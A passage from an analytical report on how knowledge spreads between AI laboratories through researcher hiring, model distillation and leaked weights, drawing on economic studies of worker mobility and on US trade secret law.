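The slow spread is more striking because the patents on these inventions were public, so colleagues could have read them even before the recruit arrived. Most of them presumably lacked the tacit knowledge that isn't in a patent, such as how to get the invention to work reliably or which variations are worth trying. The results suggest that this knowledge reaches people who work closely with the recruit much more readily than it reaches the rest of the firm.

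The figures probably understate how fast knowledge spread. If a recruit and five new colleagues jointly patent an invention that builds on her earlier work, Singh and Agrawal count the citation as hers, even though the five may have learned a great deal. Some of the persistence may also come from division of labor. Teaching takes time on both sides, and a firm that employs the leading expert on a subject may see no need for a second one. Her colleagues may then rarely cite her earlier work because they have other work to do, rather than because they were unable to learn from her.

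If the recruit leaves again, her new employer loses much of its ability to use her ideas, so she can bargain for higher pay. Singh and Agrawal conclude that she may capture much of the value of her knowledge. Her old employer still keeps its patents, which may become more valuable if she develops the ideas further, and it may learn about her new work through former colleagues who stay in touch with her.

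The study cannot prove that hiring caused the increase. A firm might decide to enter a field, hire an expert and start reading the literature in the same year, in which case its citations of her patents would have risen even without her. Firms also choose whom to hire, so a randomly chosen inventor would probably have less effect than the recruits in the study. Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas.

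### Does hiring make a firm more productive?

A citation shows that a firm used an idea, but not whether the idea was worth anything. Danish records linking workers to employers allow a more direct test. Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, compared the value each manufacturing firm produced per worker with that of the firms its new employees came from. Their data cover more than 600,000 job changes from 1995 to 2007.

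The World Bank's *The impact of hiring workers from more productive firms* reports that firms became more productive after hiring from more productive firms. The average gain was equivalent to 0.35 percent per year and lasted about four years. Firms that hired from less productive firms neither gained nor lost. Better educated and more experienced recruits brought larger gains, but workers with medium skills also brought some.

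The gain was twice as large when the recruit came from the same sector, yet hired engineers transfer more knowledge when their expertise is far from the new firm's own. Both findings can be true if the best recruit works in the same industry but knows a part of it that the new employer doesn't. Samsung's recruits fit this description, since they knew how to make chips that Samsung had never made.

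Stoyanov and Zubanov controlled for the recruits' own abilities and for earlier changes in the firms' productivity, but they could not tell whether recruits taught their colleagues or did better work because their new jobs suited them. A firm with good prospects may also attract people from better firms and then improve for reasons unrelated to the recruits.

Akerman and Holzheu (2025), in *The Role of Workers in Knowledge Diffusion Across Firms*, reduced this last problem by using events that firms did not choose. When foreign demand for a Swedish manufacturer's products falls, the manufacturer sheds workers, and nearby firms in the same industry find it easier to hire. Those firms' productivity rose more when the manufacturer was highly productive. Akerman and Holzheu estimate that a hiring firm closes 13 to 21 percent of its productivity gap with its recruits' former employers. If those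 employers produce 20 percent more per worker, the hiring firm gains roughly 3 to 4 percent.

Small steps like these can add up across an economy. In Akerman and Holzheu's model, workers' moves account for at least 44 percent of the growth in average productivity among Swedish manufacturers. That figure depends much more on assumptions than the 13 to 21 percent figure. For example, the model assumes that a recruit from a less productive firm can never make her new employer less productive.

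### Researchers on the move

The available figures for AI laboratories track the movement of people rather than ideas. The best come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results. Google DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

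These ratios are a limited measure of how knowledge spreads, because they depend on how many people a laboratory hires as well as how many leave. Suppose two laboratories each lose 20 researchers in a year, and one hires 40 people while the other hires 440. Their ratios are 2 and 22, but each has lost the same number of people who could share what they know with a competitor. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152 percent per year and DeepMind's by 27 percent, so growth explains much of the difference between their ratios. The number of people who leave would be more useful, but Nolan does not give it.

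Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 60 percent went to three direct competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The losses were heaviest among specialists in language models and in systems that also handle images or sound, the fields where competition is strongest. These specialists made up 19.2 percent of the people leaving DeepMind but only 15.6 percent of those joining.

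Two of the best-known departures came within days of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 named authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind. In August, DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three other senior researchers to start a company, Discovery Loop.

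Current and former employees told Nolan about several causes of the departures, including rivals' pay offers, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, adds that DeepMind lost more staff as it tightened its rules on publishing research, which included a six-month delay for some sensitive papers, according to the Financial Times. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. The timing alone is weak evidence, but if they are right, rules meant to keep DeepMind's ideas out of journals encouraged the researchers who had them to leave.

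### What do such people bring?

According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most sought-after researchers know things that their publications and software leave out. They have a sense of which ideas are worth trying and practice in running experiments on a huge scale, and they can also persuade other leading scientists to join them.

The first two are the kind of tacit knowledge that seems to spread slowly in the patent data. A researcher can describe a training method in an afternoon, but colleagues cannot learn from a description how to tell which of fifty proposed experiments deserves a month of the laboratory's chips. They can learn by watching her choose and seeing how the choices turn out, which may take years. Meanwhile, the laboratory can benefit by letting her decide. One person in charge of a large training run can affect the whole product, so a laboratory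 may gain a lot from her even if nobody learns to do what she does.

Recruits who can bring colleagues along could speed up the transfer of knowledge. In Singh and Agrawal's data, people who had already shared a patent with the recruit accounted for 22 percent of the increase, although they must have been a small part of most firms. Team members who move together already know how to work with one another and have less to explain. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel had worked together for years before they arrived at Anthropic.

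No one has measured these effects in AI laboratories, but employers' willingness to pay is some evidence that they matter. Google spent more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the team from Character.AI, the company he founded after leaving Google. However, the payment shows only what Google expected to gain, and Shazeer later left again.

### Copying without hiring

OpenAI was able to use the transformer without hiring Shazeer. Google published the design in 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, eight years before Shazeer joined the company. A published design is easier to copy, but competitors have also caught up when a laboratory revealed much less.

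The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 had only limited public information, and they finished years before Jumper left DeepMind. The laboratories that followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models are a less clear case, because some may have distilled other models or heard things from friends at OpenAI. Gossip among researchers is one of the channels that Epoch AI lists. Some also needed several times less computation than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much as training o1, although its figure for o1 is largely a guess.

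Epoch AI compares such episodes to the four-minute mile. Runners had tried for years to break four minutes, and after Roger Bannister did it in 1954, others soon followed. In research, news that something works can change which experiments are worth paying for. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for making a model reason better. Each costs $10 million to test, and a success would be worth $200 million, but the laboratory sees only a 20 percent chance that any of the ten will work. The first test has a 2 percent chance of success, so it is worth $4 million on average. That is less than the test costs, so the laboratory doesn't try any of the ideas.

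Now a rival releases a model that reasons well, and the laboratory concludes that one of its ten ideas must be right. The first test has a 10 percent chance of success and an expected value of $20 million, twice its cost. On average, the laboratory finds the right idea after five or six tests, which cost about $55 million. If the rival's product also rules out seven of the ideas, the average falls to two tests and $20 million.

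A recruit from a rival could identify the right idea on her first day, so the laboratory would not have to test the others. This helps less the more outsiders can already learn from the rival's product. Her experience of getting the idea to work stays useful for longer, because outsiders cannot see it in the product. The known cases of copying may make it look easier than it is, since a laboratory that tries to reproduce a breakthrough and gives up has little reason to announce it.

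Ideas that spread this way, or through job moves, help a weaker laboratory catch up only if it gains more than the leaders do, and Epoch AI doubts that it does. Some researchers leave OpenAI for a smaller company such as Mistral, but others leave universities, which have little computing power, for companies that have a lot. The leading laboratories also read academic papers and can copy what they find in open models. They also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 per year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for prices in each country. Zeki's figures are consistent with this, since most people who left DeepMind went to other rich laboratories.

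However, firms that exchange equal numbers of employees do not necessarily gain equal knowledge. In the Danish data, firms gained from hiring people from more productive firms but not from less productive ones. If the same holds for AI, when a weaker laboratory and a leading one swap one engineer each, the weaker one gains more, but it would probably still not catch up. The Swedish firms closed at most about a fifth of the productivity gap, and an AI laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can test far fewer of the ideas that a recruit brings.

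## Does distillation spread know-how the way departing employees do?

Distillation mostly doesn't spread know-how the way departing employees do. A developer that distills a rival's model acquires abilities without learning how the rival produced them, while one that hires the rival's engineer learns how but still has to produce them itself. Stolen weights contain all of a model's abilities and some information about its design. The routes also differ in speed, cost and reach, and in how much the recipient can still use after a route is closed.

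| | Outputs (distillation) | Stolen or leaked weights | People who change jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Some of the teacher's abilities | All of the model's abilities and part of its design | Know-how, including knowledge of what failed |
| Speed | Days to collect answers, weeks or months to train on them | Immediate, once the software works | A warning on the first day, judgment over months or years |
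| Cost of another copy | Access fees and more training | Almost nothing to copy, a lot to run | Another salary |
| Recipients at one time | Everyone who can get access | One after a secret theft, anyone after a public leak | One employer |
| What the recipient needs | A good base model, chips, skill in choosing data | Chips and software | Able colleagues, chips to test ideas |
| Direction | From whichever model is better at a task | From the owner to whoever gets the file | Both ways, often toward richer laboratories |
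| Detection | The provider sees requests but not their purpose | Obvious after a public leak, perhaps never after a secret theft | The move is public, the conversations are not |
| After the route closes | The abilities remain but age | The file remains but ages | The recruit keeps having ideas |

### Finished abilities without an explanation

CNAS notes that a developer can target particular skills for distillation through the prompts it sends and how many of them it sends. If its model is bad at repairing databases, it can spend a month's budget on prompts about database repair, and its model should improve even if nobody on the team understands why the teacher model is good at it. The developer could recruit a database specialist instead, but she could only help her new colleagues build the skill into their model, not transfer it directly.

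Distilled abilities may also have gaps. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, wrote in a February 2026 brief that distillation transfers abilities "with minimal performance loss". *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that most research checks only a headline score, and that a student can keep this score while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds that a student's predictions can differ considerably from its teacher's even when the student does well on tests. A developer that tests only the skills it wanted to copy may not discover the gaps until customers report them.

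Distillation can sometimes pass on part of the method. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher that can recite its training data will expose its students to that data. The teacher's developer may have paid experts to write it. But the recipient would not know which answers were recited, or why the developer had chosen that material.

### Speed, price and reach

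Distillation takes weeks or months, but how soon a recruit is useful depends on what she knows. Her new employer can apply what she knows about fine-tuning to a base model it already has, but it has to wait for its next large training run to use what she knows about pre-training.

If a provider charged $10 per million tokens, the 100 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained from Claude would cost $1 million, about what OpenAI or Anthropic pays three junior researchers for a year. A second rival would have to buy its own answers unless the first shared the ones it had bought. Copying stored answers, like copying weights, costs almost nothing, whereas a company that wants to hire an engineer away has to outbid the current employer.

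Many developers can distill the same model at once. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including patents, academic papers and recruitment notices. Reuters found that Chinese organizations are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. Several documents may come from the same organization, so the review doesn't show how many organizations do this. But the academic papers suggest that the practice is not limited to the companies that American laboratories have accused.

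### Both routes need a capable recipient

The best argument for treating distillation like hiring is that neither helps an incompetent developer much. The engineers Samsung hired from Silicon Valley were valuable because the company also spent heavily on research. Distillation likewise requires a good base model and a team that knows how to use the stronger model's answers. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) asks whether talk of distillation distracts from the fundamental capability that makes Chinese laboratories so competitive.

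Research on AI workers supports the same point for hiring. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) studied their moves between listed American companies and found that these contributed to productivity. The gains depended on how the receiving firm was organized, and flat, lean firms benefited most. Most listed companies use AI but don't build frontier models, so the study is better evidence about a bank hiring a machine learning engineer than about Anthropic hiring from DeepMind.

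Distillation and hiring do not require the same competence from the recipient, however, and using stolen weights requires less than either. A developer with a modest team can distill if it has a good recipe, and teams such as OpenThoughts have published theirs. A recruit who knows how to run a training job on 50,000 chips can use very little of that knowledge at a company with 500.

### Do followers gain more than leaders?

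Distillation and hiring would also be alike if both helped weaker laboratories more than strong ones. Distillation mostly does, because a frontier laboratory has little to learn from the answers of a model that is worse at nearly everything. However, Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Some also train on those models' answers, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, attributes part of the attraction to the fact that an American laboratory may lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model, while the terms for GPT and Claude forbid the equivalent. The companies that learn from others' models are still mostly followers, but not all of them are Chinese.

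The claim is much weaker for know-how, since people also move toward the richest laboratories. Epoch AI adds that some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more computation in larger training runs, so the same idea helps a laboratory more if it has more chips. As an invented example, suppose a follower has 10 units of computation and a leader has 100, and a recruit brings each of them the same method. If it saves the follower a fifth of its computation and the leader half, the follower can now do what used to take 12.5 units and the leader what used to take 200. The leader's advantage has grown from tenfold to sixteenfold. Other methods may work equally well at any size. But a ban on hiring from leaders might not protect their lead, since they may gain more from the movement of people than they lose.

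### Who can see the transfer?

A provider has a record of every request to its model, far more than an employer has of a former engineer's conversations. But according to Brookings, legitimate use is hard to distinguish from an industrial distillation campaign. A company that sends 100,000 programming problems may be training a model or fixing its own software.

Investigators can also examine the finished student for traits inherited from its teacher. *Asking Back* (2026) planted two conversational habits in a teacher model from Meta's Llama family and distilled it into students from three other lines of models. Both habits appeared in all three at higher rates than in comparable models without them. Neither habit was tied to particular words or sentence patterns, so a rival could not remove it by deleting a few phrases. This spread across model lines differs from subliminal learning, in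 which traits pass mainly between models with the same starting weights. However, this was a laboratory test with small students, and a habit might not survive if a developer mixed the answers of five teachers and then trained the student for months by reinforcement learning.

Nobody can plant such a marker in an engineer's memory. Her old employer may find a record of the download if she takes files, but it may never find out what she passed on from memory alone.

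### What is a secret worth when customers can use the product?

Two economists have written down a formula that helps to separate what a customer can learn from what an employee can take. Its central idea is visibility, meaning how easily an outsider can learn how a product works from the product itself. According to Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, keeping an invention secret is worth

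$$V = \tau\,(1-\xi\varphi)\,v$$

to its owner. Here *v* is the value of being the only one to use the invention, and *τ* is the strength of legal protection, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The product *ξφ*, also between 0 and 1, is how easily outsiders can see how the invention works. It has two parts because *φ* measures how easily the owner could recognize the invention in someone else's product. Outsiders do not know what to look for, so *ξ* scales the figure down for them.

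Trade secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but anyone may buy a product, take it apart and copy what they find. The law can therefore protect only the part that outsiders cannot see, which is 1 − *ξφ*.

Suppose a laboratory develops a training method whose exclusive use is worth $100 million, so *v* = 100. While the laboratory uses the resulting model only internally, outsiders see very little, and *ξφ* is 0.1. With strong but imperfect law (*τ* = 0.9), secrecy is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or $81 million. If the laboratory then sells access and *ξφ* rises to 0.6, the value of secrecy falls to 0.9 × 0.4 × 100, or $36 million. Perfect law (*τ* = 1) would raise that value only to $40 million, while reducing visibility slightly, from 0.6 to 0.5, would raise it to $45 million even under the old law. The laboratory may still be better off selling access, because without customers the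 method would probably be worth much less than $100 million.

Departing employees and distilling customers affect different parts of the formula. The employee knows things that no customer can see, and *τ* measures how well the law stops her from passing them on. Ganglmair and Reimers mention that many trade secret lawsuits concern former employees or business partners. The customer learns from the product, which raises *ξφ*, and better law against theft does little to prevent this. The economists assume that owners notice every theft, but they suggest that *τ* could also stand for legal strength multiplied by the chance that the owner notices. If our laboratory notices only half of all thefts, *τ* drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and the $36 million becomes $18 million.

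### Evidence from 1.45 million patents

An inventor who does not want to rely on secrecy can publish the invention in a patent instead. In the model, a patent is worth *φ*(1 + *λ*)*v*. Visibility helps here because the owner can spot imitators, and *λ* is a small bonus for advantages such as licensing. The inventor chooses the patent if

$$\varphi \ge \frac{\tau}{1+\lambda+\xi\tau}$$

Stronger trade secret law raises this threshold, so inventors keep secret some inventions of middling visibility that they would otherwise have patented. In simulations by Ganglmair and Reimers, with *λ* at 0.1 and *ξ* at 1, strengthening the law from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the threshold from 0.31 to 0.45. Their simulated processes have visibilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, and their products from 0.25 to 1. For a fixed set of inventions, the share of processes with patents falls from 58 to 40 percent, a drop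 of almost a third, and the share of products falls from 92 to 73 percent, a drop of a fifth.

To see whether this happens in practice, they used the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly all US states adopted at different times from 1981 onward. Adoption usually strengthened protection, raising a state's score on an existing 0-to-1 index by 0.42 on average. The economists took 1.45 million patents whose American inventors and owners were all in a single state, and classified a patent as a process patent if at least one of its main claims described a process. They compared changes in states and fields where protection grew with changes elsewhere.

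| | Full-point rise in the index | Average rise at adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Process patents | −11.9% | about −5.0% |
| Product patents | −1.4% | about −0.6% |

The small drop in product patents could be due to chance. A different statistical method, better suited to fields with few patents, gives larger drops for a full-point rise, about 23 percent for process patents and 7.5 percent for product patents. When the economists pretended that each state had adopted the law one to four years early, they found no effect, so an existing trend probably doesn't explain the drops.

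Training methods are processes in this sense, and a chatbot is a product. But the effect came mostly from fields such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals, where firms tend to protect an invention with either a patent or secrecy. It was close to zero in fields such as semiconductors and telecommunications, where firms combine the two. AI looks more like the second group, so the study is weak evidence that better legal protection would make laboratories more secretive about training. Laboratories also reveal much of their research in papers instead of patents, and the study did not cover papers.

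Even where stronger legal protection increases secrecy, it may help or harm innovation. Researchers cannot count secret inventions, so Ganglmair and Reimers simulated the effect on innovation. In their simulations, moderate protection encouraged research that would otherwise have been unprofitable, while very strong protection did more harm by hiding results from later inventors. The best level of protection was higher when research was expensive, as it is at the frontier of AI.

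### Where the formula fits distillation badly

The formula uses a single number for visibility to cover both seeing how an invention works and being able to imitate it. That number cannot be right for both when a rival can use distillation to copy much of a model's behavior while the training method stays almost as secret as before.

One way to fix the calculation is to split the value in two. Suppose that $60 million of our laboratory's $100 million comes from abilities that no one else can offer, and $40 million from a method that will also produce the next model. Selling access raises visibility to 0.6 for the abilities but leaves it at 0.1 for the method. With *τ* = 0.9 for both, the abilities are worth $21.6 million as a secret and the method $32.4 million, for a total of $54 million. The original calculation gave $36 million because it applied the 0.6 visibility to the method as well.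 If an engineer then takes the method to a rival, the laboratory loses mainly the $32.4 million.

Visibility is also a fixed property of an invention in the model, like the shape of a gear, but a company that sells access to an AI system can change what it shows from one day to the next. Interconnects reports that Google's Gemini quickly went from exposing its chains of thought to hiding them, probably for fear of distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that technology could help solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). However, customers may want to check the reasoning. Toner describes a similar trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping a product easy to use. In the formula, hiding the chain of thought might lower *ξφ* from 0.6 to 0.4, which would benefit the laboratory as long as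 it loses less than a third of *v* as a result.

Someone who buys a gear can also study it forever, while an API customer has access only as long as the provider allows it. The model leaves out time, which greatly affects how much a follower gains.

### After access ends

A student model keeps the capabilities it learned after the provider closes its developer's accounts. The developer also keeps the stored answers and can use them to train its next model. But those answers come from an aging teacher model that the developer can no longer query.

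A recruit's knowledge of her old laboratory ages too, and the recipe she remembers may be obsolete within a year or two. Her ability to judge experiments lasts longer, and she can use it to invent things that nobody at her old laboratory thought of. The strongest reason to regard the routes as different is that know-how can help a follower improve faster, while distillation raises the level of its model.

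Suppose two followers have models that score 100 on some scale and gain 2 points per month from their own research. The first distills a better model, jumps to 112 and then loses access to that model. The second hires a team that raises its pace to 3 points per month. After a year both have reached 136, and from then on the second is ahead. This assumes the faster pace lasts, which it may not, since Danish firms' gains from good recruits faded after about four years.

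The AI race in late 2026 looks at first like a test of this. In a December commentary on the Chinese site iFeng, the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng notes that no Chinese model remains in the top ten of an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with a score of 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that the gap may be as long as nine months and mentions a crackdown on distillation among the causes. One would expect this if Chinese developers had depended on answers from American models and were now losing access to them.

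However, Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder reasoning problems, real software engineering tasks and more private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, so its fall in rank reflects what the new index measures. Perhaps distilled models do better on familiar tests than on new ones, but chip shortages and faster progress in the United States would also widen the gap. Ahmed lists export controls as another cause.

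tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think it is more useful to ask what the gap would look like if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those that depend on the United States, and they put distillation, espionage and returning researchers in the second group. Returning researchers fit there only at first. If American progress stopped tomorrow, a distiller would soon run out of better answers to copy, whereas a researcher who had moved to Beijing would carry on working. After a few years, her contribution would be as homegrown as anyone's.

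### Can a distilled model help find the next advance?

Epoch AI treats distillation and copying know-how as ways to catch up, and a laboratory's own innovation as the only way to move past the frontier. It adds that catching up makes overtaking easier later. This is fair to distillation but understates the value of hiring, because recruits do more than repeat their old laboratory's work. Samsung's recruits, for instance, went on to design the company's next memory chip.

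A developer that distills another model also gains know-how, but mostly from the filtering and reinforcement learning it still has to do itself. Engineers who do this work for two years become good at it. They might have become equally good using human-written examples, so the know-how comes from practice rather than from the teacher model, although distillation can give them something worth practicing on sooner.

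The distinction between abilities and know-how blurs as models take over more AI research. A model that can design good training experiments has, in a sense, some of the know-how. A rival that distills this ability gets a tool for finding methods, though it doesn't learn the ones its competitor uses. Qi considers such self-improvement an increasingly important factor in the competition between the two countries. It probably favors the leaders at first, because they can use a new model on their own research before they sell access to it and, as Epoch AI points out, can run more copies. A follower that distilled a capable model but had few chips would have little computing power for its experiments.

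### Do distillation and hiring replace or reinforce each other?

Distillation seems to replace hiring in some cases but not others, depending on the work the recruit would have done. Distilled answers can replace experts who write training examples, so a developer that loses access to a good teacher model would need more of these experts. They do not have to come from a rival laboratory, so hiring them would not necessarily increase poaching.

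Distillation and hiring are more likely to reinforce each other when the people hired are researchers who know how to train models. The OpenThoughts results suggest that a good training recipe can matter more than a strong teacher model. An engineer who has worked on such a recipe at a frontier laboratory could tell a rival which questions to ask Claude, how to filter the replies and when to stop, so the rival would gain more from the same tokens. Distillation would also help the engineer, because some training methods work only on models that are already good, and distillation can supply one.

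No one has measured whether hiring replaces distillation or reinforces it. *AI Spillover is Different* looks only at job moves. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) uses online career histories to examine whether a firm's position in the hiring network helps predict its later performance, beyond what its number of AI workers predicts. A researcher could combine such data with the dates on which providers hid their models' chains of thought or closed groups of accounts. If hiring replaces distillation, developers that lost access should begin to recruit more people from frontier laboratories. If the two reinforce each other, developers that already employed such people should lose the most when access ends, because they had been learning more from each answer. The researcher would need to know who was distilling beforehand, which only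 the providers and the distillers now know.

The effect of restricting distillation or hiring depends on whether the two substitute for or reinforce each other. If developers can use one in place of the other, restricting one will push them to the other, and the capability lag may hardly grow. If the two reinforce each other, restricting either makes the other less valuable, so a provider that stops distillation also reduces what its rivals gain by hiring its engineers.

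## How far does trade secret law stop knowledge from spreading, and does it cover distillation?

Trade secret law already limits what an engineer may tell a new employer, and some American officials want to treat distillation as theft too. But the law targets dishonest ways of getting information and lets people learn what they can from a product they have bought. It therefore covers some of the ways knowledge leaves a laboratory much better than others.

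### What the law forbids and what it allows

The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, protects information only if it is valuable, reasonably well guarded and not "readily ascertainable" by proper means, so a firm cannot claim something a competitor could easily look up. *Trade Secrets, Non-Competes, and Mobility of Engineers and Scientists* (Png, 2012) reports that earlier law protected only information that a business was continuously using. The Uniform Act dropped that condition, so it can also protect information about failed attempts, such as a laboratory's list of abandoned training methods.

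To win a case, the owner must also show that someone obtained, disclosed or used the secret wrongfully. Federal law counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage as "improper means". Conduct can be improper even if it is otherwise legal. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) describes a 1970 case in which someone photographed a half-built DuPont chemical plant from a low-flying plane. Taking the pictures broke no law, but DuPont had fenced off the site, and the court held that the photographer had wrongfully taken its secrets.

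Under both state and federal law, reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and independent discovery are proper means of learning a trade secret. A patent differs mainly in that its owner can enforce it even against someone who came up with the invention alone. But a patent expires after 20 years, while the owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and can keep the protection forever. If that protection also applied against independent discoverers, few firms would bother with patents, and a firm could spend years on research only to learn that a competitor already owned the result.

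Until 2016, firms had to bring most civil trade secret claims under state law, while a 1996 federal law provided criminal penalties. That year, the Defend Trade Secrets Act added a federal civil claim. It passed the Senate by 87 votes to 0 and the House by 410 to 2, according to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* (2026). State law remains in force, so an owner can choose between state and federal court. The Act also lets a judge order the seizure of stolen material before the defendant knows about the case, and it protects whistleblowers.

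### Do stronger laws reduce spillovers?

Wang (2023), in *Trade Secrets Laws and Technology Spillovers*, estimated how much the Uniform Act reduced the benefit that firms get from each other's research. The study covers 4,156 listed American firms from 1980 to 2015. For each firm *i*, Wang added up the research of technologically similar firms:

$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} R_j$$

Here *R*ⱼ is firm *j*'s research spending over five years, with recent years counting for more. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two firms' patents are. Suppose firm A files three patents in chip design and four in software, while firm B files four in chip design and three in software. The weight is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so $100 million of research by B adds $96 million to A's total. A drug company with no patents in either field has a weight of 0, so its research adds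 nothing.

Wang then split each firm's total by whether the other firms were headquartered in a state with the Uniform Act. When the part from states without the Act was 10 percent larger, the firm filed about 0.60 percent more patents. The same increase in the part from states with the Act went with 0.44 percent more patents, which is 27 percent lower. For the firm's own research spending, the difference was 51 percent.

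The study compares firms within the same industry and year, so a general boom in software, for example, cannot explain the result. But by the end of the period only Massachusetts and New York had not adopted the Act, and something else about those two states might make their research easier to learn from. Wang also warns that total spillovers might not fall if both states adopted it. Another limitation is that a company's headquarters may be far from its laboratories. Wang found even larger differences for profits and stock market value, but unlike the result for patents, they disappeared when the analysis controlled for lasting differences between individual firms.

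### How much less do engineers move?

Wang found that fewer inventors moved to a firm when similar firms were in states with the Uniform Act. Png measured job changes more directly, using a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still work for the same employer. The data cover 79,124 engineers, scientists and technicians from 1994 to 2008. Png scored each state's trade secret law from 0 to 1. California's score rose by 0.417 when it adopted the Act in 1985.

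A difference of that size was associated with a monthly rate of job changes 0.4 percentage points lower among engineers and scientists with postgraduate degrees. On average, 2.2 percent of the people in the survey changed employers each month, so a fall of 0.4 points is about a sixth of all job changes. At a constant monthly rate, the share of people who change jobs within a year would fall from about 23 to 20 percent. Png found no clear effect on technicians or on engineers with only a bachelor's degree, who probably know fewer valuable secrets.

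Only 11 states changed their laws enough during those years to alter their scores, so the estimate relies mostly on differences between states. California's change came before the survey data begin. The effect was weaker in states that enforced non-compete agreements, probably because employers there had an easier way to keep employees from leaving for a competitor.

Job moves fell by a sixth, which is still less than the fall in spillovers that Wang found, but both estimates could be right. An engineer who changes jobs may say less under a strict law than under a lenient one. If a sixth fewer people move and each of them passes on 15 percent less (an invented figure), the knowledge that travels with them falls by 29 percent. The people whom the law keeps from moving may also know the most, since the effect was concentrated among the most educated. The law can also reduce spillovers that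 don't come from job moves. Ganglmair and Reimers found that firms in some fields respond to stronger protection by patenting fewer of their processes, which leaves competitors fewer patents to learn from.

### When a court can block the move itself

Courts in some states go further and stop a person from taking a job because she would "inevitably disclose" her old employer's secrets, without requiring proof that she has disclosed or used any. The best-known case concerns William Redmond, who managed sports drinks at PepsiCo and accepted a job at Quaker, a competitor, in 1994. He had never signed a non-compete agreement, and he had promised Quaker not to reveal anyone else's secrets. The court still kept him out of the job for about five months, reasoning that he would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's plans unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information".

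Contigiani and colleagues studied how such rulings affected innovation, using the patents of 353,889 American inventors from 1976 to 2003 and weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. Two to four years after a state's courts accepted the doctrine, its inventors produced 4 to 6 percent less by this measure than they otherwise would have. The fall was about 7 percent when the researchers compared only Illinois, where the PepsiCo case took place, with seven other Midwestern states. After five years they could no longer detect an effect with confidence, partly because fewer inventors remained in the data.

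Contigiani and colleagues found no support for the expected explanation, that ideas from different firms were combined less often when people could not move. Some of the decline came from firms keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, but they also found a decline where such a switch was unlikely. Their results fit best with inventors losing motivation. A good patent shows other employers what its inventor can do, which helps her less if a court can stop them from hiring her. They could not test this explanation sharply, but a later study, summarized in ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets*, found that the doctrine flattened the pay that workers could expect over their careers, which would weaken the same incentive.

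Rejecting the doctrine seems to increase job moves. Png and Samila, in *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, found that engineers and scientists changed jobs 15 percent more often where courts had ruled against it.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, is one of the states that reject the doctrine. Png describes a case there in 2000 in which Intel tried to use the doctrine to keep four engineers from working on fast networking chips at Broadcom. The judge refused to restrain three of them, and barred Broadcom from employing the fourth before the trial on the ground that that engineer was "not trustworthy". A laboratory in San Francisco can likewise expect a good chance of stopping an engineer who has behaved dishonestly, but little chance if the engineer simply knows a lot.

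### What the 2016 Act changed

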